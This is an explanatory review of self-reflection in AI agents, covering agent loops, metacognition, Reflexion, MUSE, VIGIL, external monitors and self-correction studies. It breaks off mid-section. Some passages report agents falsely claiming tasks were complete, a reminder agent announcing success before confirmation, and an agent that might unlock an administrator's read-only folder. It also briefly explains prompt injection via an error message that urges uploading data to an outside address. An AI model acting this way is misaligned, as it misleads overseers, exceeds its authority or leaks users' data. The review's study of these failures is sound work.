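# Self-reflection in AI agents: how they monitor themselves, revise strategies and detect unusual or hostile situations

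## What counts as self-reflection in an AI agent?

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal by choosing actions, reading the results and acting again. Most agents now rely on a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to continue any text it receives. They use it to write and run code, search the web, edit files or book travel with little human guidance. Self-reflection is any step in which an agent examines its own output, plan, past actions or internal state and may change what it does as a result. Engineers want it because long tasks tend to go wrong partway through, when no person is watching. Safety researchers are also interested because the same ability might help an agent resist an attack or recognise that it is being tested.

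### The agent loop

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent of this kind as the sum of a language model and a harness. The harness is ordinary computer code that prepares the model's input and carries out the actions the model requests. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the two work together in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first combines the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools into one text, the prompt. The model responds with either a final message for the user or a request to use a tool, for example to run a command. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the end of the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds, which stop when the model produces a message and no further tool request.

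Suppose a user asks an agent to total some sales figures and save the result as a file in the folder /workspace. The model reasons that it should compute the totals and then write them to a file, and it issues the command. Normally this creates the file and the agent moves on. But if someone has made the folder read-only, so that programs can open files there but not create them, the command returns "Permission denied". This message becomes part of the prompt for the next round, and what the agent does next depends on how the model responds to it.

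Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, use just such a folder to illustrate how much an agent takes for granted. The user's instruction never mentioned permissions; the plan depended on them anyway. (Codex's harness puts a list of writable folders into the prompt, which brings this particular assumption into the open, provided the list is right.) Singh and colleagues write the full record of a run, its trajectory, as a sequence

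τ = (o₀, r₁, a₁, o₁, …, r_T, a_T, o_T),

where o₀ holds the instruction and the first observation, and each later round adds some reasoning r, an action a and the observation o that follows. In the example, a₁ is the write command and o₁ is "Permission denied".

### Inside the model

The model splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which mixes in information from earlier tokens and transforms the result. The numbers produced along the way are the model's activations. The model uses the final layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Activations can hold information that never appears in the text. Van Duijn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a small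 model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without showing it a board. The researchers could read the positions of the pieces from the activations of a middle layer. When they edited those activations to represent a different board, the model predicted moves that were legal on that board.

A model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training covers all later training, in which developers use example answers, human judgements of the model's replies and often tasks with checkable results to turn the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Both stages complicate the study of self-reflection, because people often write things like "wait, let me double-check that", and a model can learn to produce the phrase without doing the checking. Researchers have to find out by experiment whether any checking accompanies the phrase.

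### Monitoring and control

In the 1970s the developmental psychologist John Flavell introduced the term metacognition, roughly "thinking about thinking". It covers the processes that monitor and control other thinking processes in the same system. The framework that most AI researchers borrow comes from Nelson and Narens's *Metamemory* (1990), which divides thinking into an object-level and a meta-level. The object-level does the work, such as memorising a list of words, and the meta-level holds a model of how that work is going. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level up to the meta-level. Control is when the meta-level starts, continues or stops something at the object-level. Nelson and Narens compared control and monitoring to speaking and listening through a telephone handset. Control returns no information by itself, so a system that controls its own work also needs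 a separate way to monitor it.

Monitoring can also occur without control. Nelson and Narens sketched a "spylike" mechanism that receives information about a system but has no power over it. An agent that writes "this folder appears to be read-only" and then carries on with its original plan fits this description quite well.

Monitoring can also be inaccurate, which may lead to poor control. In one of Nelson and Narens's experiments, college students studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they recalled only 49% on the test. They may have misjudged their memories and stopped studying too early, although Nelson and Narens allowed that motivation could have played a part. Because such judgements are unreliable, they argued that researchers should treat a person's report about their own mind as a reading from an imperfect instrument and measure its errors.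 The same approach suits language models, whose training text is full of people describing their inner lives.

Applying the framework to agents takes some care because in many of them the two levels are roles rather than separate parts: one model writes the command and, a round later, comments on how it went. Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognition in LLMs*, surveyed the field and found no agreed definition of "metacognition", with many authors applying the word to any revision of an answer. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026) argues that reflection and retry loops usually revise a local answer and leave the run as a whole unregulated. In the locked-folder example, correcting a typing error in the command is a local repair, while asking whether /workspace is still the place to save anything, or whether to stop and consult the user, regulates the run. Shakarian (2026), in *Toward Artificial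 Metacognition*, likewise finds that AI research has made most progress on detecting errors and has done very little on deciding where to direct effort or when to give up.

### Four things that share a name

The simplest thing people call self-reflection is rereading. After a failed write, for example, the harness asks the model to look over its last few steps and find the mistake. All the evidence is in the transcript, so a different model or a person could do the job equally well. A model that does this well is good at reviewing transcripts, whether or not they are its own.

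Judging the chance of success is a different skill from finding errors. Before or during a task, an agent might estimate an 80% chance that it will deliver the requested file, and researchers can score such estimates against the outcomes. An agent could correctly predict that it will probably fail without knowing which step will go wrong. Another might find every bug it looks for and still greatly overestimate its chance of success.

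Agents also make claims about their internal state, meaning their activations. An agent asked why the write failed may answer, "I was unsure about the permissions all along." That could be true of what went on inside the model when it issued the command, or it could be a guess that any reader would make from the error message. Researchers can't tell which from the transcript, so they examine the activations, or plant a known pattern in them and see whether the model reports it. A report counts as introspection only if it draws on internal state in a way no outside reader could match, though researchers disagree about the exact criteria.

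Finally, a separate program may monitor the agent. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes monitors that compare an agent's behaviour with that of healthy runs, alongside fixed checks that need no language model. Other designs that Shakarian collects include a second model that learns to predict the first one's errors, a critic that writes comments, and rules that catch contradictory outputs. Whether this is self-reflection depends on what one counts as part of the self. If the harness lists the contents of /workspace after every write, the agent as a whole checks its work, and van Duijn and colleagues accept that metacognition can belong to the whole system. But the model has gained no self-knowledge, and the agent loses the ability if an engineer removes the check. Researchers who credit "the agent" with catching its own errors therefore have to specify which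 part caught them.

### From noticing to fixing

Recovering from a problem takes at least four steps: detecting that something is wrong, diagnosing the cause, revising the plan and verifying that the new plan worked. Singh and colleagues built much of this sequence into one of their training methods, in which the model labels each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The steps are worth distinguishing because an agent can succeed at one and fail at the next. With the locked folder, an agent could fail at any of them.

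An agent fails to detect an error if its script sends error messages to a log that the agent never opens. For example, the totals can be correct but the output file missing, and the agent begins the next step as though the file existed.

An agent can detect a problem but misdiagnose it. For example, it might read "Permission denied", assume the file name is wrong and try a different one. *AgentTether* (2026) points out that retrying blindly skips diagnosis altogether. Even a clear signal that the run failed doesn't show where or why. The cause may be many steps earlier, such as the agent itself locking the folder while tidying up permissions for some other reason.

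An agent can diagnose a problem correctly and still respond badly. It may state that the folder is read-only and then repeat the same command, or save the file in a temporary folder where the user will never look. Two of the models that Singh and colleagues tested each recognised a changed environment in roughly four runs out of five, but one then revised its strategy in more than three quarters of runs and the other in fewer than half.

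It is also not always obvious whether a revision is good. Singh and colleagues accept any recovery that completes the original task, including restoring write access to the folder. That seems fair in a test environment, but on a company's server an administrator may have locked the folder on purpose. An agent that unlocks it would then be overriding a decision it had no authority to change. Bolin notes that Codex's prompt includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command, and asking would be the better plan here.

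Verification is easy to leave out because nothing in the basic loop requires it. A run ends when the model produces a closing message, such as Bolin's example, "I added the architecture.md you asked for", whether or not the file exists. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a study in which agents reported tasks as complete when the state of the system showed otherwise. They observe that people make many such checks out of habit, but designers have to build them into agents. Checking that the file exists may not be enough, since *AgentTether* warns that a retry can fix the original error and break something else. For example, a retry might put the report in /workspace, as requested, but open that folder to every user on the machine.

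### Faults, novelties and attacks

An anomaly is any observation or internal state that is abnormal for the situation. A "permission denied" message is one example, but the right response depends on its cause.

A failed write may be an accident. For example, a network drive might drop out for a second, and the same command would succeed a moment later. Retrying is sensible in such cases. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) simulates these faults by making a tool time out once and then work normally.

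If the folder an agent is saving to has become permanently read-only, trying again is useless. This is an environmental novelty, meaning a lasting change that breaks an assumption behind the agent's strategy but leaves the task solvable. When Singh and colleagues construct test cases, they keep a changed environment only if the original solution fails in it and an adapted one succeeds. Whether a change counts as a novelty depends on the strategy, since an agent that had planned to save its file elsewhere would never run into the read-only folder. Some tools are broken with no way round them. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* reports that retries then fetch the same broken result, and that the most useful intervention is to end the run quickly. A cut-off stopped looping runs after 10 steps, down from 30.

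An attack differs from both because someone chose the anomaly for its effect on the agent. For example, the error message might go on to suggest uploading the report to an outside address. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. The same flexibility that helps an agent handle a novelty can lead it to follow the suggestion and hand over the sales figures. Unlike a failing network drive, an attacker can also study which messages arouse suspicion and write better ones.

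### Measuring what an agent notices

Two numbers describe how well an agent, or a monitor, notices problems:

- detection rate = problems reported ÷ all cases with a problem
- false alarm rate = problems reported ÷ all cases without one

It is easy to perfect either the detection rate or the false alarm rate by making the other worse. An agent that objects to every result detects 100% of problems but raises a false alarm every time nothing is wrong, while one that never objects raises no false alarms but misses every problem.

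Kraishan's experiment shows how much the false alarm rate matters. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, agents treated the result as a problem in 58.8% of trials, but they did the same in 26.8% of trials in which the tool call had succeeded and nothing was wrong. The undisturbed test environments sometimes returned genuine errors of their own, and Kraishan had to keep those cases out of the false alarm count. The measure also depends on what the agent writes, so an agent that registers a problem but doesn't mention it counts as having missed it.

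Signal detection theory, which Liu and colleagues describe as a leading approach to measuring human metacognition, separates the ability to tell two situations apart from a general readiness to raise the alarm. Its standard measure of the ability is

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A d′ of zero means that the alarms carry no information. Kraishan's two rates give 0.22 − (−0.62), or about 0.84, a rough figure because it pools several models and many tasks. Now take an imaginary agent that detects 90% of problems and raises a false alarm in 70% of normal cases. Its d′ is about 0.76. It looks far more vigilant on detection rate alone and is in fact slightly worse at telling a wrong result from a right one.

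How many false alarms an agent can tolerate depends on how much harm or extra work each one causes and on how rare real problems are, and this rarity matters especially for attacks. A poor detector can still be worthwhile if checking its alarms takes little effort. Shakarian cites a system for turning text into mathematical equations in which fewer than half of the error alarms were correct (a precision of 0.488). Each alarm prompted a stronger language model to attempt a correction, and the system still reached an overall accuracy of 0.877. Shakarian also cites a theorem about classification problems, which shows that a detector can identify errors very accurately without improving overall accuracy, because knowing that an answer is wrong does not supply the right one.

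## How have agents been built to monitor themselves and revise their strategies?

Designers who want an agent to recover from its errors must decide when an alarm should interrupt its work and what the agent may change in response. Some designs let it change only the answer it is writing, while others let it change its plan, its goal, its notes for the next attempt or even its own code. Engineers were building such agents well before language models, and several of the problems they ran into have come back.

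### The metacognitive loop

Anderson and Perlis, in *Logic, Self-awareness and Self-improvement* (2005), wanted to fix what they called brittleness, the tendency of a system to fail completely when conditions depart even slightly from those its designers planned for. One of their examples was a driverless vehicle in the DARPA Grand Challenge, an American race for such vehicles, which kept trying to drive through a fence it couldn't see. To detect that something was wrong, the vehicle needed only an expectation that it would move forward and a way to check whether it had.

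The metacognitive loop is a separate module that notes an anomaly, assesses it and guides a response into place. The module stores expectations with times attached. Suppose an agent is waiting in a restaurant for a guest due at noon. At noon, the expectation becomes a statement that the guest is in view, but the agent's perception adds a statement that she isn't. A standing rule checks for direct contradictions and records this one as an anomaly.

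To assess the anomaly, the module compares it with a list of known types and matches it to "missed appointment". It then consults a list of possible responses to that type, starting with a phone call. If no type matches, the module turns to general options: ask for help, proceed by trial and error, put the task on hold, give up or ignore the problem. Carrying out the response can be as simple as making the call or as involved as retraining part of the system.

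The loop also monitors its own repairs. If enough time passes without progress on a goal, the delay counts as an anomaly, and the agent must abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. Anderson and Perlis kept the module's reasoning shallow so that it wouldn't get stuck. People seem to run a similar check while they think. Shakarian describes a "judgment of solvability", by which they repeatedly decide whether a problem is still worth working on.

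Anderson and Perlis tested the loop on reinforcement learners, programs that learn from rewards which actions to take. Each learner moved around an 8-by-8 grid with rewards in two opposite corners. Once it had made 10,000 moves, enough to learn a good route, the researchers abruptly changed the reward values. Ordinary learners did worse when the change was bigger.

A second version tracked the average reward per move, the time between rewards and the reward in each square. After three violated expectations, it discarded everything it had learned and started again. It outperformed the ordinary learner when the change was large. A more careful version judged how much the world had changed and, depending on the result, did nothing, explored more for a while or relearned from scratch. This version did best overall, though it underperformed after medium-sized changes. Starting again discards useful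 knowledge, so a disproportionate response can do harm even when the agent has correctly detected a change.

The loop also improved a program that took spoken-style commands about trains. A user might ask it to send "the Boston train" to New York, see it move the wrong train, say "No" and repeat the command. The original program sent the same train again. The version with the loop treated the exchange as a contradiction, inferred that it might have misidentified the train and picked another one in Boston. If Boston had no other train, it asked the user for the train's name.

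### Goal-driven autonomy

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) introduced goal-driven autonomy for agents that must choose between revising a plan and changing the goal. For example, when a cargo ship meets the first signs of a storm, its crew could look for a faster route to port, but it may be wiser to set that goal aside for now and shelter. The paper's agent, ARTUE, worked in a simulator that the US Navy uses for training.

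Powell, Molineaux and Aha (2011), in *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge*, set out the process in detail. A planning program receives a model of the world, the current state and a goal. It returns a list of actions and a matching list of expectations:

actions = [a_c, …, a_(c+n)], expectations = [x_c, …, x_(c+n)],

where each x describes what should be true after the corresponding action. As the agent carries out the plan, it performs four tasks:

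1. Discrepancy detection compares the new state with the expectation for that step.
2. Explanation generation proposes a cause for any difference.
3. Goal generation proposes a goal that suits the explanation.
4. Goal management decides how the new goal ranks against the existing ones, and which to pursue next.

For the cargo ship, the discrepancy is the unexpected weather and the explanation is an approaching storm. The agent makes sheltering its new goal and postpones the delivery until the storm has passed. If another ship then calls for help, the same four tasks might lead the agent to put a rescue ahead of the delivery.

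Comparing expectations with the world is hard because most of what changes around an agent has nothing to do with its task. In *Self Monitoring Goal Driven Autonomy Agents* (2016), Dannenhauer describes an agent that checks the accumulated effects of its actions so far and ignores facts irrelevant to its current goal. In the locked-folder example, an agent that had created a spreadsheet at step two would still expect it to exist at step ten, but would ignore an unrelated file. Dannenhauer also wanted agents to hold expectations about their own reasoning, and reported early results in which an agent used a record of its perception, goal selection and planning to replace a faulty planner.

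Jaidee, Muñoz-Avila and Aha point out in *Integrated Learning for Goal-Driven Autonomy* that designers had to give these agents extensive knowledge about each domain, including what counts as a discrepancy and how to resolve it. Powell and colleagues tried to reduce this work by letting the agent consult an expert. The agent stored the state, the discrepancy, the explanation and the expert's recommended goal from each consultation as a case, and later reused the most similar one.

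In tests, another program played the expert. The agent reached 90% of the hand-programmed version's performance after 5 training runs in a submarine hunt, and after 15 in a scenario with a storm and an iceberg. It needed continuing criticism because, when the expert never corrected its choices after a run, a wrong assumption from early in training could persist and sometimes led to catastrophic failure. Agents that write their own lessons can fail in the same way.

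### Drafting, criticising and rewriting

A language model can comment on almost any text, which removes much of this hand-coding. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses that ability in a very simple design. The work is now dated, since it was tested on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but many later designs include some version of it.

One model acts as writer, critic and editor. If x is the task, M the model, each p a set of instructions with examples, and ‖ means joining pieces of text, then

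y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x)

fb_t = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ y_t)

y_(t+1) = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ y_t ‖ fb_t).

The first line produces a draft, the second produces feedback on the latest draft, and the third produces a new draft from the task and all the drafts and feedback so far. The second and third lines repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop or the process reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the experiments.

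In one example, the task was to write code that adds the numbers from 1 to N. The first draft added them one at a time. The feedback was that this was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 would be better, and the next draft used it. Madaan and colleagues prompted for feedback that included a specific fault and remedy. When reversing the sentiment of a review, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none.

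Self-Refine has no real trigger for revision, because the critic comments in every round whether or not anything is wrong. Only the draft can change, and nothing carries over to the next task. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) accordingly lists it among the methods that use more computation to improve an answer without further training. The critic is the only check on errors. On maths problems it usually approved the draft, and the gains were close to zero.

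### Learning from failed attempts

Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, extended reflection to whole attempts at a task and let the lessons survive from one attempt to the next. The model's weights stay fixed, so all the learning takes the form of text that the agent reads before it tries again. Written out, the algorithm is:

1. Begin with an empty memory, mem, and set t = 0.
2. The actor, a language model that chooses actions, attempts the task with mem in its prompt. This produces a trajectory τ_t.
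3. The evaluator scores the attempt: r_t = M_e(τ_t).
4. If the score counts as a success, stop.
5. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the memory, and writes a lesson: sr_t = M_sr(τ_t, r_t, mem).
6. Add sr_t to mem. If mem holds more than Ω lessons, remove the oldest.
7. Reset the environment, add one to t and return to step 2.

Shinn and colleagues usually set Ω, the maximum number of reflections kept in memory, between one and three because models at the time could read only short prompts. The evaluator varied with the task. For questions with known answers, it checked for an exact match, which amounts to telling the agent whether it was right. For programming, it ran tests that the model had written itself.

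In ALFWorld, a text-only simulator of household chores, the agent reflected if it had repeated an action and received the same response for more than three cycles, or had taken more than 30 actions. With this rule, it completed 130 of 134 tasks over 12 consecutive attempts. An agent that retried without reflecting stopped improving after six or seven attempts.

The 130 includes every task solved in at least one attempt. Reflexion also depends on being able to start over, which is easy in a simulator but impossible for an agent that has, for example, emailed the wrong customer.

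#### One task, two attempts

In *Metacognition for Unknown Situations and Environments (MUSE)*, Valiente and Pilly (2024) built their own version of Reflexion and published logs of its runs in ALFWorld. One task was to put a hot tomato in the garbage can.

One log records a failed attempt by a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with actions but keeps no lessons. The agent found a tomato on a countertop, picked it up and decided to heat it on the stove. It visited all four burners, found nothing on them and visited them again. When it tried to turn a burner on, the simulator returned "Nothing happens." The agent then considered the microwave and the oven, but it issued the command "check microwave", which also did nothing. It repeated these checks until the log ended.

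Reflexion's first attempt also failed at the burners. It stored a lesson that it had not found a hot burner and should have looked for another way to heat the tomato. The lesson ended with a plan to use the oven or the microwave on the next attempt.

The second attempt began the same way. Once the agent had the tomato, this time it listed the microwave, the oven and the burners as options and chose the microwave first. It went to the microwave, issued the command to heat the tomato and carried the tomato to the garbage can.

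A lesson like this can work without identifying the exact mistake. The ReAct agent thought of the microwave but never went to it. Advice to try the microwave first wouldn't explain that mistake, but it might still get the tomato heated.

In another log, a Reflexion agent had to put a watch in a safe. It opened the safe, found two phones inside, decided there was no room and closed the door, noting that it would follow a better plan in the next trial. It then repeatedly tried to put the watch in the closed safe. A lesson written after the run might help in the next trial, but nothing in the design made the agent stop during the attempt and reopen the door.

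### Choosing by predicted success

MUSE assesses possible actions before the agent takes them. It estimates what Valiente and Pilly call competence, the probability that the agent will complete the task if it follows a given course of action.

In the version for language models, the agent's model generates five possible continuations of the run from the current step, including the simulator's predicted replies. A small separate network takes the task, the agent's initial plan and each continuation as input, and estimates the chance of success. The agent then takes the first action of the continuation with the highest score. Valiente and Pilly trained the network on segments of earlier runs, each containing four actions and their results and labeled by whether the run eventually succeeded.

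In one task, the MUSE agent had to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. After it picked up the bowl, an imagined continuation in which it picked up the bowl again scored 0.13, while one in which it went to the sink scored 0.78, so it went to the sink. The Reflexion agent instead tried to pick up the bowl it was already holding, then searched the kitchen for a different bowl and never recovered.

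The ALFWorld test covered 134 household tasks that were new to the agents. The agents used Mistral-7B, a small language model, and practiced each task five times before five test runs.

| Agent | Success without practice | Success after five practice runs |
|---|---:|---:|
| ReAct | 35% | 35% |
| Reflexion | 45% | 51% |
| MUSE | 84% | 90% |

Reflexion's 51% is an average over separate test runs, with a much weaker model and less practice, so it isn't directly comparable to the 130 out of 134 tasks Reflexion completed in the original study.

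It is less clear how much of MUSE's lead comes from predicting its own success. Without practice on the new tasks, its predictions were correct only 60% of the time, yet it already completed 84% of the tasks. With practice, its prediction accuracy rose to 85%, but its success rate rose by only six percentage points. Valiente and Pilly had also trained MUSE's actor further on successful runs, and they credit this training with helping it outperform the other agents. Their comparison doesn't separate the effect of this training from that of the predictions, but MUSE already had most of its lead when its predictions were still weak.

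A second version of MUSE controls a simulated robot arm and involves no language model. It builds on Dreamer-v3, an agent that learns an internal simulator of its surroundings, known as a world model. Valiente and Pilly added a component with five outputs, ψ₁ to ψ₅, that predict whether and how soon the agent will succeed. When the agent plans, it repeatedly adjusts its internal description of the situation, s, by the rule

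s ← s + β∇ₛ(ψ₁ + … + ψ₅).

The gradient ∇ₛ gives the direction in which a small change to s raises predicted success the most, and β, set at 0.02, keeps each change small. The agent then acts on the adjusted description, so in effect it picks the action it would take in a slightly more promising situation.

After training on ten tasks, such as opening a drawer, MUSE and Dreamer-v3 both had 20 episodes at each of ten new tasks. MUSE solved seven and Dreamer-v3 solved none. Here the two agents shared the same basic architecture and training procedure, so the comparison is better evidence for the value of MUSE's added parts, the success predictor and the rule that acts on it. It also tested those parts only together.

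### Monitors outside the agent

An agent stuck in a loop may be the wrong system to detect it, so *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) gives that job to a second, smaller agent that does none of the task itself. This second agent receives the main agent's current plan, next tool call and recent actions. It uses three fixed rules to check for repetition (such as three identical calls to the same tool), tasks that are too complex or consequential, and steps that take unusually long.

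When one of the rules applies, the monitor stops the main agent and hands the task to a person. It passes on the original request, the conversation, any partial results and a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped. Asking for help is the main response in this design, whereas it was one of several fallbacks in the metacognitive loop.

Xu reports that success rose from 75.78% of 512 runs without the monitor to 83.56% of 517 runs with it. The three handovers, one of which ended in success, can't explain a rise of about 40 successes. The average run lasted roughly 10 millionths of a second without the monitor and 123 millionths with it. A language model can't respond that quickly, so the tasks were almost certainly simulated. The experiment also covered only one type of failure. The design is sensible, but these figures are weak evidence of how well it works.

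Cruz (2025), in *VIGIL*, describes a monitor that revises the agent it watches. VIGIL runs separately and reads the agent's logs, usually covering the past day. Fixed rules give each event an emotion label and an intensity between 0 and 1, so that a reminder arriving three minutes late might count as "frustration" at 0.9. The labels are a way of scoring severity; Cruz doesn't suggest that the program feels anything. Older events count for less, according to

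I_decayed = I × 0.5^((t′ − t)/h),

where I is the original intensity, t′ − t is the age of the event and h is 12 hours by default. An event from yesterday morning therefore counts for about a quarter of its original intensity this morning.

VIGIL groups the results into strengths, opportunities and failures. It then rewrites a marked section of the agent's prompt, but can't alter the part that defines the agent's core identity. It also proposes changes to the agent's code, but doesn't apply them itself.

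Cruz tried VIGIL on an artificial reminder agent with a log of 12 events. The agent announced every reminder as successful before the server had confirmed it, with an average delay of 97 seconds. No error message revealed this because every reminder eventually went through. VIGIL recommended waiting for the confirmation. With the new prompt and code, early announcements fell from 12 out of 12 to none, and the average delay fell to 8 seconds.

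During the same test, VIGIL's own diagnostic tool crashed because one function had passed another the same setting twice. VIGIL caught the error message, identified the two functions and suggested two possible fixes. It also produced a rough diagnosis of the reminder agent from data it had already stored. A person made the correction by hand before VIGIL ran again, though Cruz presents this as self-repair.

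### A model of the agent's own steps

An agent can find a faulty step more easily if it has a description of its steps. SAMI, an agent at the Georgia Institute of Technology, introduces online students to classmates with similar interests and has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters. It uses ChatGPT to extract details such as hobbies and locations from students' posts, then stores them and looks for matches. Sometimes ChatGPT extracts a detail incorrectly, and SAMI records that a student lives in a place they only mentioned.

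Kim, Islam and Goel (2026), in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents*, gave SAMI an explicit self-model that lists the agent's tasks, the methods that carry them out and the knowledge they use. If a student complains that SAMI has their location wrong, the agent compares the complaint with each task's description and selects the closest match. If no match is close enough, it stops. Otherwise it retrieves the student's original post and stored details, and ChatGPT classifies the error, for example as a detail that SAMI invented or misread. The agent then looks up the matching correction procedure, updates the record and explains the change to the student.

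Kim and colleagues built 20 test cases from real student data. The agent identified the right task and type of error in 15, corrected the record in 18 and gave an accurate, complete explanation in all 20. Most of the errors came from very short complaints. In a preliminary analysis with more detailed complaints, the agent handled all 20 cases correctly.

However, the cases test the self-model only narrowly. All four types of error they cover occur in the same task, extracting details from posts, so they can't show how well the agent would find a fault in its matching or its messages. SAMI also doesn't notice mistakes itself, since the process starts only when a student points one out.

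### Written stores of strategies

Reflexion's few lessons and the editable section of VIGIL's prompt share a design that remains in use. The agent keeps a written store of advice, consults it during later work and revises it as results come in. People can read and correct the store, and the model doesn't need retraining. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) adapts Reflexion for agents that control household devices. An evaluator scores every action, and a score of zero prompts the model to write a new plan. The store holds at most three plans and drops the oldest to make room.

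Two experiments give some idea of how much stored lessons help. Shinn and colleagues tested agents on 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require reasoning across several Wikipedia articles. Agents that saw a written lesson about their latest attempt as well as the record of it were 8 percentage points more accurate than agents that saw only the record. In the ALFWorld test by Valiente and Pilly, Reflexion's success rate rose by six points over five practice runs, while the ReAct agent, which stores nothing between runs, did not improve. Both gains are useful but modest. VIGIL's reminder agent improved much more, but its code was changed as well as its prompt, so written advice alone can't explain the improvement.

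Much depends on how the agent's store of lessons changes over time. Dropping the oldest lesson is simple but may discard the most useful one. Valiente and Pilly instead had the model condense its lessons into summaries as they accumulated, and write about successes as well as failures. They counted a lesson as good if the agent had failed before writing it and succeeded afterward, and as bad if the reverse happened. They then trained the model to write more of the good kind. This test is reasonable, but an agent sometimes succeeds on the second try by luck, and the lesson it wrote in between still counts as good.

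Alternatively, a person can approve the lessons. In the naval simulator, the agent that Powell and colleagues built looked for features shared by several stored cases and proposed general rules, such as seeking shelter at signs of a storm. The expert could accept or reject each rule. This catches mistaken lessons before they spread, but it takes the expert's time. It could also help protect against sabotage, since anyone who can slip text into the store can influence every later run that reads it.

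The designs differ most in what sets off a revision and in how much they allow to change:

| Design | What it monitors | What triggers a revision | What may change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive loop (2005) | Expected results and progress | A violated expectation or a lack of progress | Beliefs, actions or learned behaviour |
| Goal-driven autonomy (2010) | The predicted state after each action | A difference from the observed state | The goal, and the plan with it |
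| Self-Refine (2023) | The current draft | Every round, up to a limit or stop signal | The draft |
| Reflexion (2023) | A whole attempt and its score | A failed, repetitive or overlong attempt | Written lessons for the next attempt |
| MUSE with a language model (2024) | Predicted success of imagined continuations | Every step | The next action, written lessons and the success predictor |
| Separate monitor with handover (2025) | Repetition, complexity and delay | A fixed rule | Who carries on with the task |
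| VIGIL (2025) | Logs of past behaviour | Severity scores above a threshold | Part of the prompt, plus code changes that a person must apply |
| SAMI's self-model (2026) | User complaints, matched to a list of tasks | A complaint or a request for an update | Stored facts about the user |

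## Does reviewing its own work make an agent's answers better?

A review can repair a wrong answer or spoil a right one, so its value depends on how often each happens. Suppose a model answers a share a of questions correctly. When it reviews its answers, it spoils a share b of the right ones and repairs a share c of the wrong ones. Its new accuracy is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)c.

Suppose a model first answers 80% of questions correctly (a = 0.80), and its review spoils 6% of the right answers (b = 0.06) and repairs 20% of the wrong ones (c = 0.20). Its accuracy then falls slightly, from 0.80 to 0.80 × 0.94 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.792. The model repairs wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which it spoils right ones, but it started with four times as many right answers as wrong ones.

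Review helps if the new accuracy is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides leaves (1 − a)c > ab, or

c/b > a/(1 − a).

c must be greater than b at 50% accuracy, more than four times b at 80%, and more than 19 times b at 95%. At 80%, the model above would have to repair over 24% of its wrong answers. A strong model therefore has to be much more selective about which answers it changes.

### Review without outside help

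Intrinsic self-correction means revising an answer without new information from outside the model, such as a test result or a person's comment. Huang, Chen and colleagues defined the term in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). They asked each model to answer a question, review its answer and then answer again using the review. The models they tested are now obsolete, but the paper's objections still apply to newer studies.

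GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after it reviewed its answers once, and to 89.0% after a second review. GPT-3.5 lost only about one percentage point on the same problems, but on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The wrong options in that test often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues thought that asking the model to look for problems could lead it to choose one of them.

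Earlier studies had reported gains, partly because some of them, including Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. The model then never changes a right answer, so b is zero and accuracy can't fall. With this method, GPT-3.5's maths score rose from 75.9% to 84.3%.

Other studies compared a single answer with a method that queries the model many times. Huang and colleagues instead gave each method nine responses. A debate between copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% on the maths problems, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%. They also found that a poor first prompt could make review look useful. When they moved the detailed requirements for a writing task from the Self-Refine study out of the review prompt and into the first prompt, first drafts scored 81.8 and review lowered the score to 75.1.

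### Is the error hard to find or hard to fix?

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors but they can correct them* attributes the problem to error detection. It reports that going back to a suspected mistake remained effective even when the separate model judging the steps was right only 60–70% of the time. Zhou (2026), in *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, also describes detection as the main bottleneck.

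Models may miss errors in their own work that they would recognise in someone else's. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), most models corrected the same error less often when it appeared in their own output than when it came from someone else. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) puts the average "blind spot" at 64.5% across 14 open models, and reports that adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. Since one word was enough to start the correction, the models presumably already had the knowledge they needed.

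Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' written reasoning in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. Several open models often corrected the errors before finishing the answer, even without special training in long reasoning. This more optimistic result is compatible with the earlier finding, since a model can correct many of its own errors and still correct fewer than it would in another's text.

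### How people and models revise

In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) gave the same revision task to non-expert online workers and five models (Llama-3.1-405B, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1). Each answered a question, then saw an earlier answer and chose whether to keep or change it.

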